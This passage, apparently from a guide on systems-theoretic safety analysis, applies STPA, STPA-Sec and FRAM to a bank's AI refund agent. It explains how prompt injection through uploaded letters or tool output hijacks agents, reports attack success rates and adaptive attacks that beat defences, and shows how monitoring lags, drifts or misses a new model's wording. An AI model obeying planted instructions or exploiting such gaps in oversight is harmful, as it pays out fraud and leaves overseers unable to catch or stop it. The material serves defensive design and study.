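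Johnson applied STPA-Coordination to fitting unmanned aircraft into military and civil flight operations, and compared the results with an official functional hazard analysis, which examines what would happen if each of a system's functions failed. STPA-Coordination gave additional insights into hazardous coordination and additional recommendations. Johnson calls the results "promising", which seems fair. But because the comparison was with a different kind of method, it doesn't show which of these additions came from the coordination steps and which would have come from ordinary STPA anyway. As with STPA-Teaming, the method's inventor also carried out the analysis.

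Johnson's other case was a friendly-fire accident from the 2003 Iraq war involving the Patriot, a highly automated air defence system. CNAS, an American defence think tank, describes two incidents early in the invasion in which US Army Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, and attributes them to a complex mix of human and machine failures. Johnson investigated the Patriot case using CAST-Coordination, a version of the method for analysing past accidents. Compared with the official government investigations, it had advantages in identifying what influenced the accident and in generating recommendations.

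Scott McCarthy's earlier MIT thesis used STAMP, without Johnson's extension, to analyse the shooting down of the Tornado on 22 March 2003. Comparing an analysis like this with one of the same accident that includes the coordination steps would be a better test of what the extension adds than comparing the extended analysis with a government report.

Later studies have mostly applied the method to new systems. In the thesis *A Model-Based and System-Theoretic Approach to Design Advanced Autonomy*, Pennington (2024) analysed a "loyal wingman", an AI-controlled aircraft that flies alongside human pilots in combat. Pennington identified 290 loss scenarios and causal factors and drew 83 design considerations from them. Pennington and colleagues recorded that building this analysis in modelling software took 54 hours. The later steps required more creativity and knowledge of the system than the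 early ones, so a bank couldn't save much by giving the work to someone who had never seen the refund service. *Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination* (Pennington, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) then presented the method in the journal *Safety Science*.

Two more theses followed in 2025. *Safety-driven Concept Development using System Theoretic Process Analysis Extended for Coordination* (Matarazzo, 2025) derived 139 design constraints for a team of autonomous satellites. That case is relevant to companies in one respect, because it concerned coordination between levels of the control structure, like that between senior management and a department. *Model-Based Approach to Support Safety Driven Design and Satisfy MIL-STD-882E Requirements* (Shea, 2025) followed a small unmanned aircraft through two design reviews and produced 41 design considerations for the first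 and 78 for the second.

These numbers are good evidence that people other than Johnson can use the method and that it gives them plenty of material. They don't show much about quality, for the same reason that the count of 250 risks at NASA doesn't. Johnson also supervised Pennington, Matarazzo and Shea, so the method has had less independent use than a reader might assume from the number of studies.

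Another case comes from outside that group, at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) studied a five-day course for drone operators, with a day and a half in the classroom, a day in a simulator and two and a half days of flying. Each operator managed up to three drones and alternated between the roles of mission operator, who gives the drones tasks and watches what they find, and vehicle operator, who looks after launches, landings and batteries.

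The researchers analysed two sessions held on 1 February 2024. Strong gusts interrupted one, and the other went ahead in low cloud and poor visibility. They had voice logs, system messages, observers' notes and debriefs, so they could compare what people said at the time with what they remembered later.

The study found coordination problems under all nine of Johnson's elements, often under several at once. Operators were sometimes unsure whether a colleague was giving a command or making a suggestion, particularly while swapping jobs, and this delayed tasks. Alerts such as "new detection" worked, but when several drones were flying there were sometimes too many alerts, and operators missed things or responded late. The drones' fallback procedures were reliable when a link failed or a battery ran low, but operators were uncertain which sensor a drone would prioritise and whether it would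 continue a task.

Stensrud and colleagues present the interface and training changes they derived as proposals, and they report no measurements from before and after. Their results therefore don't support their conclusion that the changes "directly improved" the clarity of authority and how well operators could predict events. Their observations are more convincing, because they come from recordings of people at work and don't depend on whether the proposals succeeded.

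The researchers suggest trying the method beyond aircraft, in maritime, cyber and humanitarian systems. Applying it to company departments would be a bigger step. Drone operators share a screen and a mission, and they discover misunderstandings within minutes, whereas product and security teams have different screens and targets, and a misunderstanding between them can last for weeks. This could make the method more useful at a bank, since there is more to go wrong, but the main causes could equally lie in budgets and promotions, which none of these studies examined.

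The confusion between commands and suggestions seems the finding most likely to carry over, because it requires only two people whose roles change and a message that one of them could read as either. The bank could check for it in an afternoon by having the analyst show security's last few messages about the refund tool to the product engineers who received them and ask each engineer separately which ones were orders.

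## Including attackers in the analysis

Most of the loss scenarios so far begin with an honest mistake inside the bank. The customers who invent phone calls are dishonest, but they only exploit mistakes the three units have already made. Someone determined to steal from the bank could do more, such as falsifying the records that the units use to coordinate. If the analyst ignores such people, the bank may adopt changes that work only if everyone is honest.

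### Starting from losses

Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, adapted STPA for this purpose and called the result STPA-Sec. In STPA-Sec, security specialists begin with the losses and look for what in the system's structure would let an attack cause them, whereas they often begin by asking who might attack a system and how. Young and Leveson intended the analysis for a team of security specialists, operations staff and experts in whatever the system does.

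An analyst who has already done an ordinary STPA can reuse its losses, hazards, control structure and unsafe control actions. In the fourth step, the analyst adds deliberate causes to the accidental ones. An adversary might cause an unsafe action directly, or corrupt the feedback to mislead a controller into taking it. The table gives illustrative examples for the refund agent.

| Unsafe action | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause |
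|---|---|---|
| The agent pays a refund the bank does not owe | A customer misremembers a phone call | A customer invents a phone call |
| Product restores refunds during security's suspension | Security closes the wrong incident record | Someone falsifies the record to show that the suspension has ended |
| Product raises the refund limit during a fraud | Satisfaction scores are high because most customers are honest and happy | Satisfaction scores are high because the fraudsters are happy too |

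The last row was in the example from the start. The fraudsters corrupt the product team's feedback without breaking into anything, and probably without knowing the dashboard exists.

One change will often deal with both accidental and deliberate causes. If product has to confirm with security's incident lead that a suspension is over, it matters much less whether the record is wrong by accident or by design. But attackers can choose when to act. If a gap opens only when two unlikely things happen on the same night, a bank might tolerate it, even though an attacker could wait for the first and then cause the second. Estimates of how often accidents coincide are therefore a poor guide to attacks. STPA's worst-case rule helps because it doesn't allow analysts to dismiss an unsafe action as unlikely.

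### What threat modelling does better

Security teams more often use threat modelling, listing the routes an attacker could take into a system and deciding how to block each one. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Nandy, 2026) applies this method to systems in which several AI agents pass messages to one another. It lists 14 routes by which hostile instructions could reach an agent and tests them all on a system of six agents. Instructions that arrived through a tool's output succeeded in 43% of attempts. Four design changes cut the overall success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. One of them, giving each agent only the tools its role required, completely stopped attackers from using one agent to gain another's privileges.

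STPA-Sec would not have produced those numbers. "The agent pays a refund the bank does not owe" describes what the bank must prevent, but an engineer also needs to know which inputs to protect and how much each protection helps. Threat modellers know what attackers can currently do, so they can also judge which weaknesses need attention first.

STPA-Sec can also miss risks to data. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* criticises the method for leaving out some issues that don't affect safety, and proposes adding data flows to the analysis. A control structure shows commands and feedback, so it can omit places that hold customers' records but control nothing, and records can leak from those places. If a developer at the bank kept a copy of real accounts for testing, the copy would not appear in the diagram, although a thief could cause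 the same harm with it as with the original.

STPA-Sec has the advantage of covering what people do about an attack. One of Nandy's four defences was a detector for unusual messages between agents, which caught 84% of the attacks that spread through the agent coordinating the others. Suppose the bank installs a similar detector and it raises an alarm at two in the morning. The security team assumes the product team will respond, the product team assumes the security team will, and the agent keeps making payments. Fleming remarks in *Introduction to STPA‐Sec* that cybersecurity generally takes a software-oriented perspective, which may be why a threat model can describe the detector in detail but include little about who should respond to its alarms.

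Starting from losses also helps with attacks nobody has thought of yet. For example, a lower refund limit reduces the cost of each false refund, whatever trick the customer used. Young and Leveson present STPA-Sec as an addition to traditional security methods, and the bank would be unwise to treat it as a replacement.

### One weakness in three queues

Prompt injection shows why the bank needs both. An attacker hides hostile instructions in text that an AI agent reads, so that the agent follows them as if they came from its owner. The phone-call trick differs slightly because the customer gives the agent false information rather than instructions. Either can lead to H-1, in which the refund service pays refunds the bank does not owe.

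David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why prompt injection is so hard to fix. In SQL injection, a database runs text from a web form as a command. Developers can prevent this because databases can handle commands and data separately. A language model has no such division and predicts the next token, or piece of text, from everything it has read so far. David C concludes that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection and should use safeguards outside the model to limit what it can do. An organisation that can't tolerate the remaining risk may have chosen a bad use for a language model.

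Suppose the product team lets customers upload letters to support their claims, and a member of staff finds that the agent approved a claim because a letter told it to. Model risk can reasonably call this a limitation of the model, since the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data. Security can call it a vulnerability, because an outsider has made the bank's software misuse its access. Product can call it a design trade-off, because the agent would be safer if it couldn't read letters, or couldn't pay, but customers would wait longer. All three are right, and each label sends the problem to a different place. (The details are illustrative.)

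| Unit | Label | Where it goes | When the unit closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model risk | Model limitation | A list of known limitations for the next committee meeting | When the committee has recorded it |
| Security | Vulnerability | A queue with severity ratings and deadlines, then the model supplier | When the supplier releases a new version |
| Product | Design trade-off | A list of possible changes to the service | When the head of product accepts the risk |

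All three units could close their entries while the agent was still reading letters and paying claims. Even the supplier's new version would do nothing until product installed it.

Software companies have trouble with the same question. Microsoft rates prompt injection in its products by the effect on security. For example, the rating is "critical" if an attacker can use it to steal another user's data without that user doing anything. Microsoft assesses problems with what a model writes, such as false or offensive content, separately and gives them no severity rating. That is sensible for a company deciding which updates to release first, but if the bank copied the scheme, the queue a weakness went into would depend on what happened to go wrong in the first report. A letter that made the agent insult a customer might go to the team that handles content, although the next letter could use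 the same weakness to obtain a payment.

People also disagree about whether a vulnerability exists. TecnetOne, a security company, describes a dispute in which the engineer John Russell reported four vulnerabilities in Microsoft Copilot and Microsoft replied that none met its criteria. *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, by the security company Tenable, records a similar disagreement, in which the vendor said that the problem Tenable had found was not a security issue because an existing feature should prevent it. Tenable first asked GitHub for a contact on 9 July 2025, but GitHub wanted the report through a portal that Tenable couldn't use. On 6 August Tenable found instructions to send the report to Microsoft instead, and Microsoft opened a case that day, four weeks after Tenable's first request.

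*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes that AI vulnerabilities often fall outside traditional threat models, which makes them harder to classify, report and fix. The analyst at the bank doesn't need to settle on one label, as long as they write a single loss scenario under H-1, link all three entries to it, and keep the scenario open until the service meets the safety constraint.

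### How well current defences work

Labels might matter less to the units if the model itself could be made to resist hijacking. Models have become much harder to hijack, but the results depend heavily on the test. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, because the attackers could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. To succeed, an attack normally also had to leave no sign in the agent's final reply, so staff who read only those replies would have noticed nothing wrong.

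The developers have since published results for newer models. The table combines figures from Anthropic and OpenAI that appeared in VentureBeat, The Decoder and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The tests differ, so the rows don't form a ranking.

| Model and test | Successful attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, one attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
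| The same after 200 attempts | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| The same after 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8, browser, no safeguards | 31.5% | VentureBeat |
| The same with safeguards | 0.5% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5, browser, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan's general test, 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, instructions typed into the chat | 0.05% | TechRepublic |
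| GPT-5.6 Sol, instructions in other content the agent reads | 3.77% | TechRepublic |

A bank can't work out its risk from the success rate of a single attempt. If every attempt on Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 25 attempts. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, which is lower than independence would imply but far higher than 17.8%.

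In the Opus 4.8 results, most of the protection came from safeguards added to the model, so it matters who controls them. Suppose model risk approves the refund agent with the safeguards on, and product later turns them off because they slow the service down. The agent still runs the model that model risk tested, but without most of its protection. The analyst should therefore add the safeguards to the control structure and find out who can change them.

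The two GPT-5.6 figures matter to the product team's decision about letters. When the agent read only what customers typed, most attacks would have been of the first kind. Uploaded letters expose it to the second kind, which succeeded far more often in OpenAI's tests. The product team sees uploads as a small new feature, but unless someone tells the model risk team about them, the bank will rely on an approval given without considering letters.

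Defences also look better when the attacks don't change. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), most researchers have tested their defences on fixed lists of attacks. It examined five defences that had almost completely stopped such attacks, and an attack that adapted to the defence got past all except Progent, which restricts the tools an agent can use. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern when attackers tried to make a model reveal information. The strongest defences that relied on the model held for 247 to 277 rounds and then failed, while a filter on the model's output let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. That result may not carry over to refunds, because a filter can check a reply for a known secret, but a false refund looks much like a real one.

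A larger collection of attacks is not necessarily a better test. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, Zorz (2026) reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may repeat the same attack many times. If the security team tells the model risk team that the agent survived 10,000 attacks, the model risk team should ask how many of them were different.

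On this evidence, limits outside the model seem safest. The payment system could reject any refund above £60 whatever the agent had read, although false refunds of £60 would still get through. The bank can't pass the remaining risk to a supplier. Mick McNeil, who runs the AI company Deliverance AI, says that no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection (Constantin, 2026, *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*). Vendors benefit if banks accept this, but the test results support McNeil.

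### When security conflicts with other aims

A security measure can work as intended and still cause a different loss. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in Washington State that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device. The device disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off, as happens on a ferry. When the ferries reached port, the rental cars wouldn't start, and they blocked the ferry system until enough tow trucks arrived.

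An urgent patch could put the bank in a similar position. Suppose the supplier releases a version of the model that resists the instructions in the letters. Security wants it installed today. Model risk approved the old version and needs three weeks to test the new one, which might refuse honest claims or misread account records. Installing the new version untested could lead to H-1 or H-2 (withholding refunds the bank owes), and keeping the old one while attackers are using the weakness could lead to H-1.

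If the bank always sided with the same unit, it would sometimes make the wrong decision. The analyst can look for a way to change the context instead. For example, product could send staff every claim that includes a letter until model risk finishes testing. Customers would wait longer, but neither unit would have to accept the danger that worries it most.

Fixing a weakness may take more than one patch. Fortune (2025) reported on EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft's Copilot that the security company Aim had found. Microsoft attempted a fix in April 2025 and discovered further problems in May. A model risk team that had spent those weeks testing the first fix would have had to start again.

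Aim did not publish its research until Microsoft had completed the fix. This secrecy protects users, because publishing a weakness early can help attackers. Inside a bank, it can also leave validators uninformed. Suppose the supplier tells the security team in confidence about a new weakness, and the team tells nobody else. A week later, the model risk team approves a second agent, for mortgage complaints, built on the same model. The validators did their work properly, but they didn't know to test for the weakness.

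Security could avoid this without revealing how the attack works. The validators need to know which model is affected, what kind of input is involved and what the worst result would be. They could then delay the approval or require staff to check the second agent's decisions. One or two validators could see the full details if they had to design a test.

### One analysis or several

These conflicts are the best argument for analysing safety and security together. If security and model risk work on separate projects, security might recommend immediate patches and model risk might recommend longer tests, and the bank would discover the contradiction during an emergency. A joint team would find it in time to agree on what to do. The bank also can't always tell an attack from an accident when it has to act. If forty customers describe phone calls that never happened, someone has to stop the payments,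 whether the customers are fraudsters or misunderstood the same misleading letter from the bank.

A joint analysis has drawbacks, though. Threat modelling for AI agents is specialised work that changes from month to month, and an analyst who knows the refund process well may know little about it. Product staff would sit through long discussions of attacks they can do nothing about. More people would learn of unfixed weaknesses. Model risk's validators would lose some of their independence if they helped design the safeguards.

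Alternatively, specialists can do their own analyses using one shared control structure. *A Systems Approach for Eliciting Mission-Centric Security Requirements* (2017) supports this arrangement. It uses STPA-Sec to model the system and suggests that analysts can then use the model for more quantitative work on vulnerabilities and threats. At the bank, the security team could study attacks in private while the model risk team studied the agent's errors, both using the same list of losses and the same control structure diagram.

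This works only if people keep the diagram up to date. When security discovers the agent's second account, it has to add the account to the shared diagram and tell the other units, or model risk will continue to assume that withdrawing one account stops the payments. Teams may also read only their own part of the diagram and so miss the gaps between units.

For three units and one agent, it is probably better to do the first three steps of STPA together and let the specialists write most of the loss scenarios separately. They should then meet again before the bank changes anything. For instance, security would present the emergency patch without describing the attack, and model risk and product would each explain how the patch would affect their work.

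## Writing the fixes and keeping them valid

By the time the three units meet again, they will have a long list of loss scenarios and probably a few vague remedies, such as "improve coordination on fraud". Nobody could tell whether the bank had carried out a remedy like that, so a useful fix has to be specific enough that a test could show it wasn't met.

Reversing an unsafe action gives the wording of a requirement but not its numbers. In an example from Leveson and Thomas, an aircraft's automatic brakes must come on within "TBD" (to be determined) seconds of touchdown, and nobody can test the brakes until an engineer fills in the number. At the bank, the missing details are mostly names and deadlines.

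### From findings to requirements

Before writing rules for the units, the analyst should ask whether the bank could remove the hazard. Leveson gives the example of a dangerous power source behind a door. A controller could detect that the door is open and turn off the power within a few milliseconds, but engineers could instead run the circuit through the door, so that opening it cuts the power without a controller. If removing the hazard is impractical, the next best choice is to make it less likely, then to stop it from leading to a loss, and finally to limit the damage. Engineers should record why they rejected a better option, because people who later change the system will need to know.

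For the refund agent, the equivalent is to stop it from paying any claim that depends on a phone call and send those claims to staff who can see the phone records. This would end the phone-call trick without any coordination between units. But if, say, a third of all claims mention a call and the bank has too few staff to check them, it might make this change later, when the payment system can look up calls itself. Customers will also find other tricks, so the bank needs rules for stopping and restarting the agent in any case.

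The table turns five findings into requirements. The details are illustrative.

| Finding | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| No unit stops the fraud | Security's incident lead must suspend refunds within ten minutes of a confirmed fraud, without asking another unit | Run an unannounced drill at night on a test copy of the service |
| Security and product give conflicting orders | A suspension stands until the incident lead lifts it; a unit that disagrees can appeal to the executive on call, who must decide within an hour | Order an engineer to restore refunds during a suspension |
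| Nobody picks up a job that security hands over | The sender keeps the job until a named person accepts it, and phones the manager on call if nobody accepts within 15 minutes | Hand over a job on a Friday evening |
| Product restores refunds too early | Refunds stay off until the trick has failed in 50 test conversations and the payment system shows no refunds leaving any of the agent's accounts | Ask for restoration with one condition unmet |
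| The units may respond too slowly | The payment system must limit how many refunds the agent can pay each minute | Submit more refunds than the limit allows |

The incident lead is a sensible choice because security responds fastest of the three units, but the bank also has to start sending the security unit information about false refunds.

One person can have the duty to stop refunds while others are also allowed to stop them. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing, but Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that this authority works in only one direction. The bank could let all three units suspend refunds but let only the incident lead restore them. As long as staff took over the claims, a mistaken suspension would cause some delay, whereas a mistaken restoration would let the fraud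 resume. It would also prevent two units from lifting their suspensions at the same moment because each assumed the other's would stay in place.

A rule for conflicting orders works only if people know it. Before the 2002 collision over southern Germany, the designers of the collision-avoidance system had already decided that pilots should follow the system if it conflicted with the ground controller, and they expected airlines to train pilots to do so. Leveson and Thomas report that the airline involved had not provided this training for a long time, and that apparently nobody was making sure it did. At the bank, the engineers on call likewise need to have practised refusing an order to restore refunds.

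For a handover, the word "accepts" means that a ticket system's automatic receipt is not enough. Without the 15-minute limit, a sender who gets no reply might wait until Monday.

The condition for restoring refunds is weaker than it looks, because the agent doesn't always respond to a trick in the same way. A trick that still worked one time in twenty would have about an 8% chance (0.95^50) of failing in all 50 test conversations, and about a 0.6% chance of failing in all 100 if the test were twice as long. The bank could run the longer test, or restore refunds at a lower limit for the first day.

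### A time budget

The bank should set deadlines by how much harm it can tolerate, which may leave the units much less time than they expect. Suppose a gang writes a program that opens chats and tells the phone-call story, so that the agent now pays 12 false refunds a minute. The bank has started sending security a count of refunds every half hour. The table shows an illustrative response.

| Stage | What happens | Minutes | False refunds paid |
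|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Security waits for the next count | 30 | 360 |
| Triage | An analyst checks a sample of claims against the phone records | 20 | 240 |
| Decision | The incident lead finds the head of product and they agree to stop refunds | 45 | 540 |
| Revocation | Security withdraws access from all the agent's accounts | 5 | 60 |
| Total | | 100 | 1,200 |

The bank loses £72,000 on 1,200 false refunds of £60 each. If senior management can tolerate only 120 false refunds (£7,200) per incident, the whole response has to be finished within 10 minutes.

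The decision is the longest stage, and letting the incident lead act alone would shorten it. But even if the decision were instant, the response would take 55 minutes and allow 660 false refunds. Cutting out triage as well would still allow 420. Detection takes 30 minutes, three times the limit for the whole response, so the bank cannot solve this problem by reassigning authority alone. It has to detect the fraud sooner or slow down the payments.

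Slowing the payments is simpler. The number of false refunds is at most the payment rate multiplied by the response time. If the payment system capped the agent at 1.2 refunds a minute, no more than 120 could go out in 100 minutes, and no unit would have to act faster. The cap could also give an early warning. With 12 false claims arriving each minute, at least 10.8 a minute would pile up behind it. The payment system could raise an alarm after five minutes, when at least 54 would be waiting.

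The cap needs its own analysis, because any fix can introduce new hazards. The gang's claims would take up nearly all the payments the cap allows, so honest customers would wait unless claims above the cap went to staff. The cap would also have to cover all the agent's accounts together, since a separate cap on the second account would double the total. It also leaves no margin for a slower response, so 144 false refunds could go out if the response took two hours.

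The bank could instead hold each refund for 90 minutes. When security stopped the agent after 100 minutes, only the refunds approved in the first 10 minutes would have gone out, again 120 in total. Most customers would hardly notice the wait. However, this works only if stopping the agent also cancels the pending refunds.

### Stop commands that come too late

AI developers may face the same problem with their own agents. In their study of a generic developer, Carlucci and colleagues used STPA to examine a command that shuts down a coding agent. One unsafe control action is that oversight staff give this command after the agent has produced something harmful. The researchers offer two main explanations. Staff may see the need to act but lose time getting approval, or the warning may sit in a queue.

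Companies that publish a figure say a person reviews a flagged interaction about 30 minutes after it ends. Some agents work on their own for hours or up to a day. Because monitoring happens after a session, a reviewer can accept the agent's code before the monitoring result arrives. Stopping the agent then doesn't remove the code, so the company also needs a way to undo the change.

Carlucci and colleagues derive the requirement that oversight be able to detect and stop a dangerous action faster than the agent can carry it out. If it can't, the company must slow the agent down or hold its output until oversight catches up. The bank's cap and 90-minute hold are the same remedies.

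The study does not show that any particular developer's stop command comes too late. Whether 30 minutes is too long depends on what the agent can do in that time. A company could work this out from its own measurements, using a time budget like the bank's.

### Whether to add another check

After a large fraud, someone at the bank will probably suggest that another team review the agent's decisions. Sociologists and engineers have long disagreed about whether such redundancy makes a system safer.

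The sociologist Charles Perrow developed Normal Accident Theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and quickly affect one another. Extra safety devices make such systems more complicated and encourage people to take risks. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked coolant flow, and part of the core melted.

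Researchers who study "high reliability organizations" view redundancy more favourably. They looked at aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other dangerous operations that seemed to have few accidents, and found that these used backups extensively. On a carrier, at least three people control the setting of the gear that stops a landing aircraft, so one can catch another's mistake.

Dulac and colleagues disagree with both schools. They accept Perrow's criticisms of redundancy but not his conclusion that accidents are inevitable, because engineers have other ways to make systems safer. They rank redundancy among "the least effective and the most costly approaches". They would rather remove hazards, simplify designs, install interlocks, or loosen the connections between parts so that a problem in one doesn't spread quickly. In their view, air traffic control is safe largely because it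 keeps aircraft far apart, which gives controllers time to correct mistakes.

Backups can protect a fairly simple system from random failures, but they don't help if one cause defeats them all. A Lockheed L-1011 flying out of Miami lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the O-rings off the oil plugs in each one. Backups also don't help if each decision is reasonable by itself and only the combination is unsafe.

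This account of the high-reliability research comes from its critics, and their ranking of redundancy is too broad to settle every case. Having a second person check a setting on a carrier takes little effort and may well catch a slip. The bank can judge a second check by whether one cause could defeat both, as an invented phone call would if neither reviewer had the phone records. The cap on payments avoids this problem because it works regardless of what anyone believes.

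An organisation can reject duplicate checks and still keep independent ones. Leveson and Thomas describe how the US Navy's submarine safety programme divides authority among three parties. An independent technical authority decides which options are acceptable, the programme manager chooses among them, and a third organisation verifies compliance. Each has a different job, so none can assume that another is doing its work.

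### An experiment with teams of AI agents

There is some experimental evidence on whether to add reviewers or name someone responsible, although the subjects were AI agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The two goals were incompatible, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

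Each team had a project manager and eight coders, with each coder responsible for one part of the program. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points with two other models, and five points or less with the remaining two. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, and less likely to fix a danger they had found if it lay outside their own part.

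The researchers then tried several changes to the teams:

| Change | Result on the sepsis task |
|---|---|
| Agents review one another's work, with or without instructions to consider safety | Did not reliably close the gap |
| Every coder is told that they are personally responsible for safety | Did not reliably close the gap |
| Agents share a group chat | Helped partly with two models |
| The manager writes a safety specification for everyone | Helped modestly and inconsistently |
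| One coder is safety lead and may change any part of the program | Helped with most models, but unevenly |
| The team has both a safety lead and a specification | Reliably matched single agents |

The failure of shared responsibility fits a warning from Leveson and Thomas: "If everyone is responsible for safety, then nobody is."

The lead and the specification seem to work differently. Naming a lead raised the share of cases caught by 26 points on average, and a statistical analysis linked about three-quarters of that gain to coders testing more and finding and fixing more problems. The specification raised the share by 15 points but had almost no effect on those behaviours. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the specification made the coders more cautious within their own parts.

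Results on other tasks were less clear. When agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, the lead and specification together brought most teams close to the single agents, but one model's teams remained eight points behind. Diffusion of responsibility also explained less of the gap. In a third set of tasks, agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. With the model the researchers examined most closely, an independent ethics lead alone raised the teams' ethics scores above the single agent's.

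A bank can't assume that its departments would respond the same way as the agents in the study. The agents in each team shared a model and a goal, whereas product and security have different managers and targets. The lead could also rewrite anyone's work, a power that few departments would give to another. Still, the study gives the bank a reason to test a named lead before paying for more reviewers. Any lead it appoints should have access to the whole refund service, because much of the improvement in the experiment came from testing the complete program and fixing what was wrong.

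### How controls loosen over time

A requirement that passes its test can still stop working later without anyone breaking a rule. To study this, Carlucci and colleagues used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel set out in a 2012 book. While STPA analysts look for control actions that could be unsafe, FRAM analysts examine whether ordinary variations in people's work could combine to cause harm even if the controls work as designed.

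The analyst first lists the system's functions, which are activities such as "check a referred claim". Each function has up to six aspects, shown here with example entries for the bank.

| Aspect | Meaning | "Check a referred claim" |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the activity, or what it transforms | A claim that the agent passes to staff |
| Output | The result | A decision to pay or refuse |
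| Precondition | What must be true before it starts | Staff can open the phone records |
| Resource | What it uses | Staff time |
| Control | What regulates it | The rule on evidence of a promised refund |
| Time | Limits on when it happens | Within one working day |

Two functions are coupled when the output of one becomes a different aspect of the other. For example, "set refund policy" produces the rule that controls how staff check claims. The analyst considers how each output varies in normal work, such as by arriving late or being less precise than usual, and what would happen if several varied at once. "Resonance" occurs when variations that are acceptable separately combine to cause harm.

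At the generic AI developer, one function sets the policies that control four others: giving the agent work, writing the code, reviewing it and monitoring the agent. From this, Carlucci and colleagues derive a pattern they call "correlated control drift". Over several months, staff grant more exceptions to the agent's permissions and delete monitoring rules that have caught nothing, while review requirements stay the same as the amount of code grows. Each change seems reasonable, but all come from the same pressure to work quickly, so the controls loosen together. A problem that gets past one control is then likely to get past the others.

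Something similar could happen at the bank without anyone deciding to check less. Suppose staff check 100 of the 500 claims that arrive each day in January. By June there are 1,000 claims a day and staff still check 100, so the share has fallen from 20% to 10%. In the same months, security makes its alarm less sensitive because false alarms keep waking people up, and product keeps the higher Christmas refund limit because customers like it. Each unit knows about its own change but assumes the other controls are as strong as they were in January.

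Replacing the model can immediately create a gap, because the monitoring was designed around the old model's behaviour and the new one may behave differently. For example, security's monitor might search the payment records for the phrase the agent uses when it accepts a phone promise. If the new version words this differently, the monitor will find nothing and the fraud will seem to have stopped. The bank should therefore test the monitor with each new model version before installing it, and keep the old version available in case it has to switch back.

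The researchers also found that code reviewers read the agent's explanation together with its code, so they tend to confirm what the agent intended and may not judge the code independently. The same could easily happen at the bank. A clerk who first reads the agent's note that "a colleague promised this refund on Tuesday" may look less critically at the phone records. The bank could hide the note until the clerk has checked the records.

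FRAM works best when analysts can watch people work. Carlucci and colleagues could not do this, so their patterns are hypotheses for developers to check. FRAM also assumes that people and systems are doing their best, so it would not cover an agent that deliberately evaded its monitors.

### When to reopen the analysis

The bank can't repeat the whole analysis every week. Leveson and Thomas suggest recording the assumptions behind each safety control, then watching for signs that any of them are no longer true. For example, the engineers who designed the aircraft collision-avoidance system assumed that two airliners could approach each other at up to 1,200 knots, because each could fly at up to 600. If aircraft became faster, that assumption would be false, and engineers could use the record to find the parts of the design that depend on it.

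Recording assumptions helps only if somebody acts when an assumption fails. In the 1970s, engineers at a chemical company decided that a catalyst was inert and could not contribute to an accident. Its composition and manufacture changed over the years, and two explosions at the company's plants involved it. The designers of a new plant still treated the catalyst as inert, and that plant later had a serious accident involving it.

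Leveson and Thomas distinguish actions that keep an assumption true from actions that prepare for its failure. The bank assumes that security knows all the agent's accounts. Requiring security to approve any new payment account helps keep that true, and the cap on refunds prepares for the chance that it isn't. Leveson and Thomas also use "signposts", changes or events that should trigger a check. The table lists possible signposts for the refund agent.

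| Change | What the analyst should examine again |
|---|---|
| The supplier releases or retires a model version | Approval tests, monitoring and the way back to the old version |
| The agent gains a new tool, account or kind of input | The control structure and unsafe actions involving the addition |
| Anyone changes the refund limit, the cap or an alarm threshold | The time budget |
| The bank reorganises a unit, or someone with a named duty leaves | Authority, handovers and who is on call |
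| The number of claims rises by a quarter | Staff capacity and the share of claims they check |
| A false refund gets through in a way the analysis did not predict | The loss scenarios, and why the analysts missed this one |

Because STPA links each requirement to a scenario, an unsafe action and a hazard, the analyst can usually reopen only the parts that a change affects. Even so, Leveson and Thomas say that organisations often skip their procedures for reviewing changes. If the product team has to complete a long form before making a small change to the agent's instructions, the bank should probably shorten the form before blaming the team for skipping the review.

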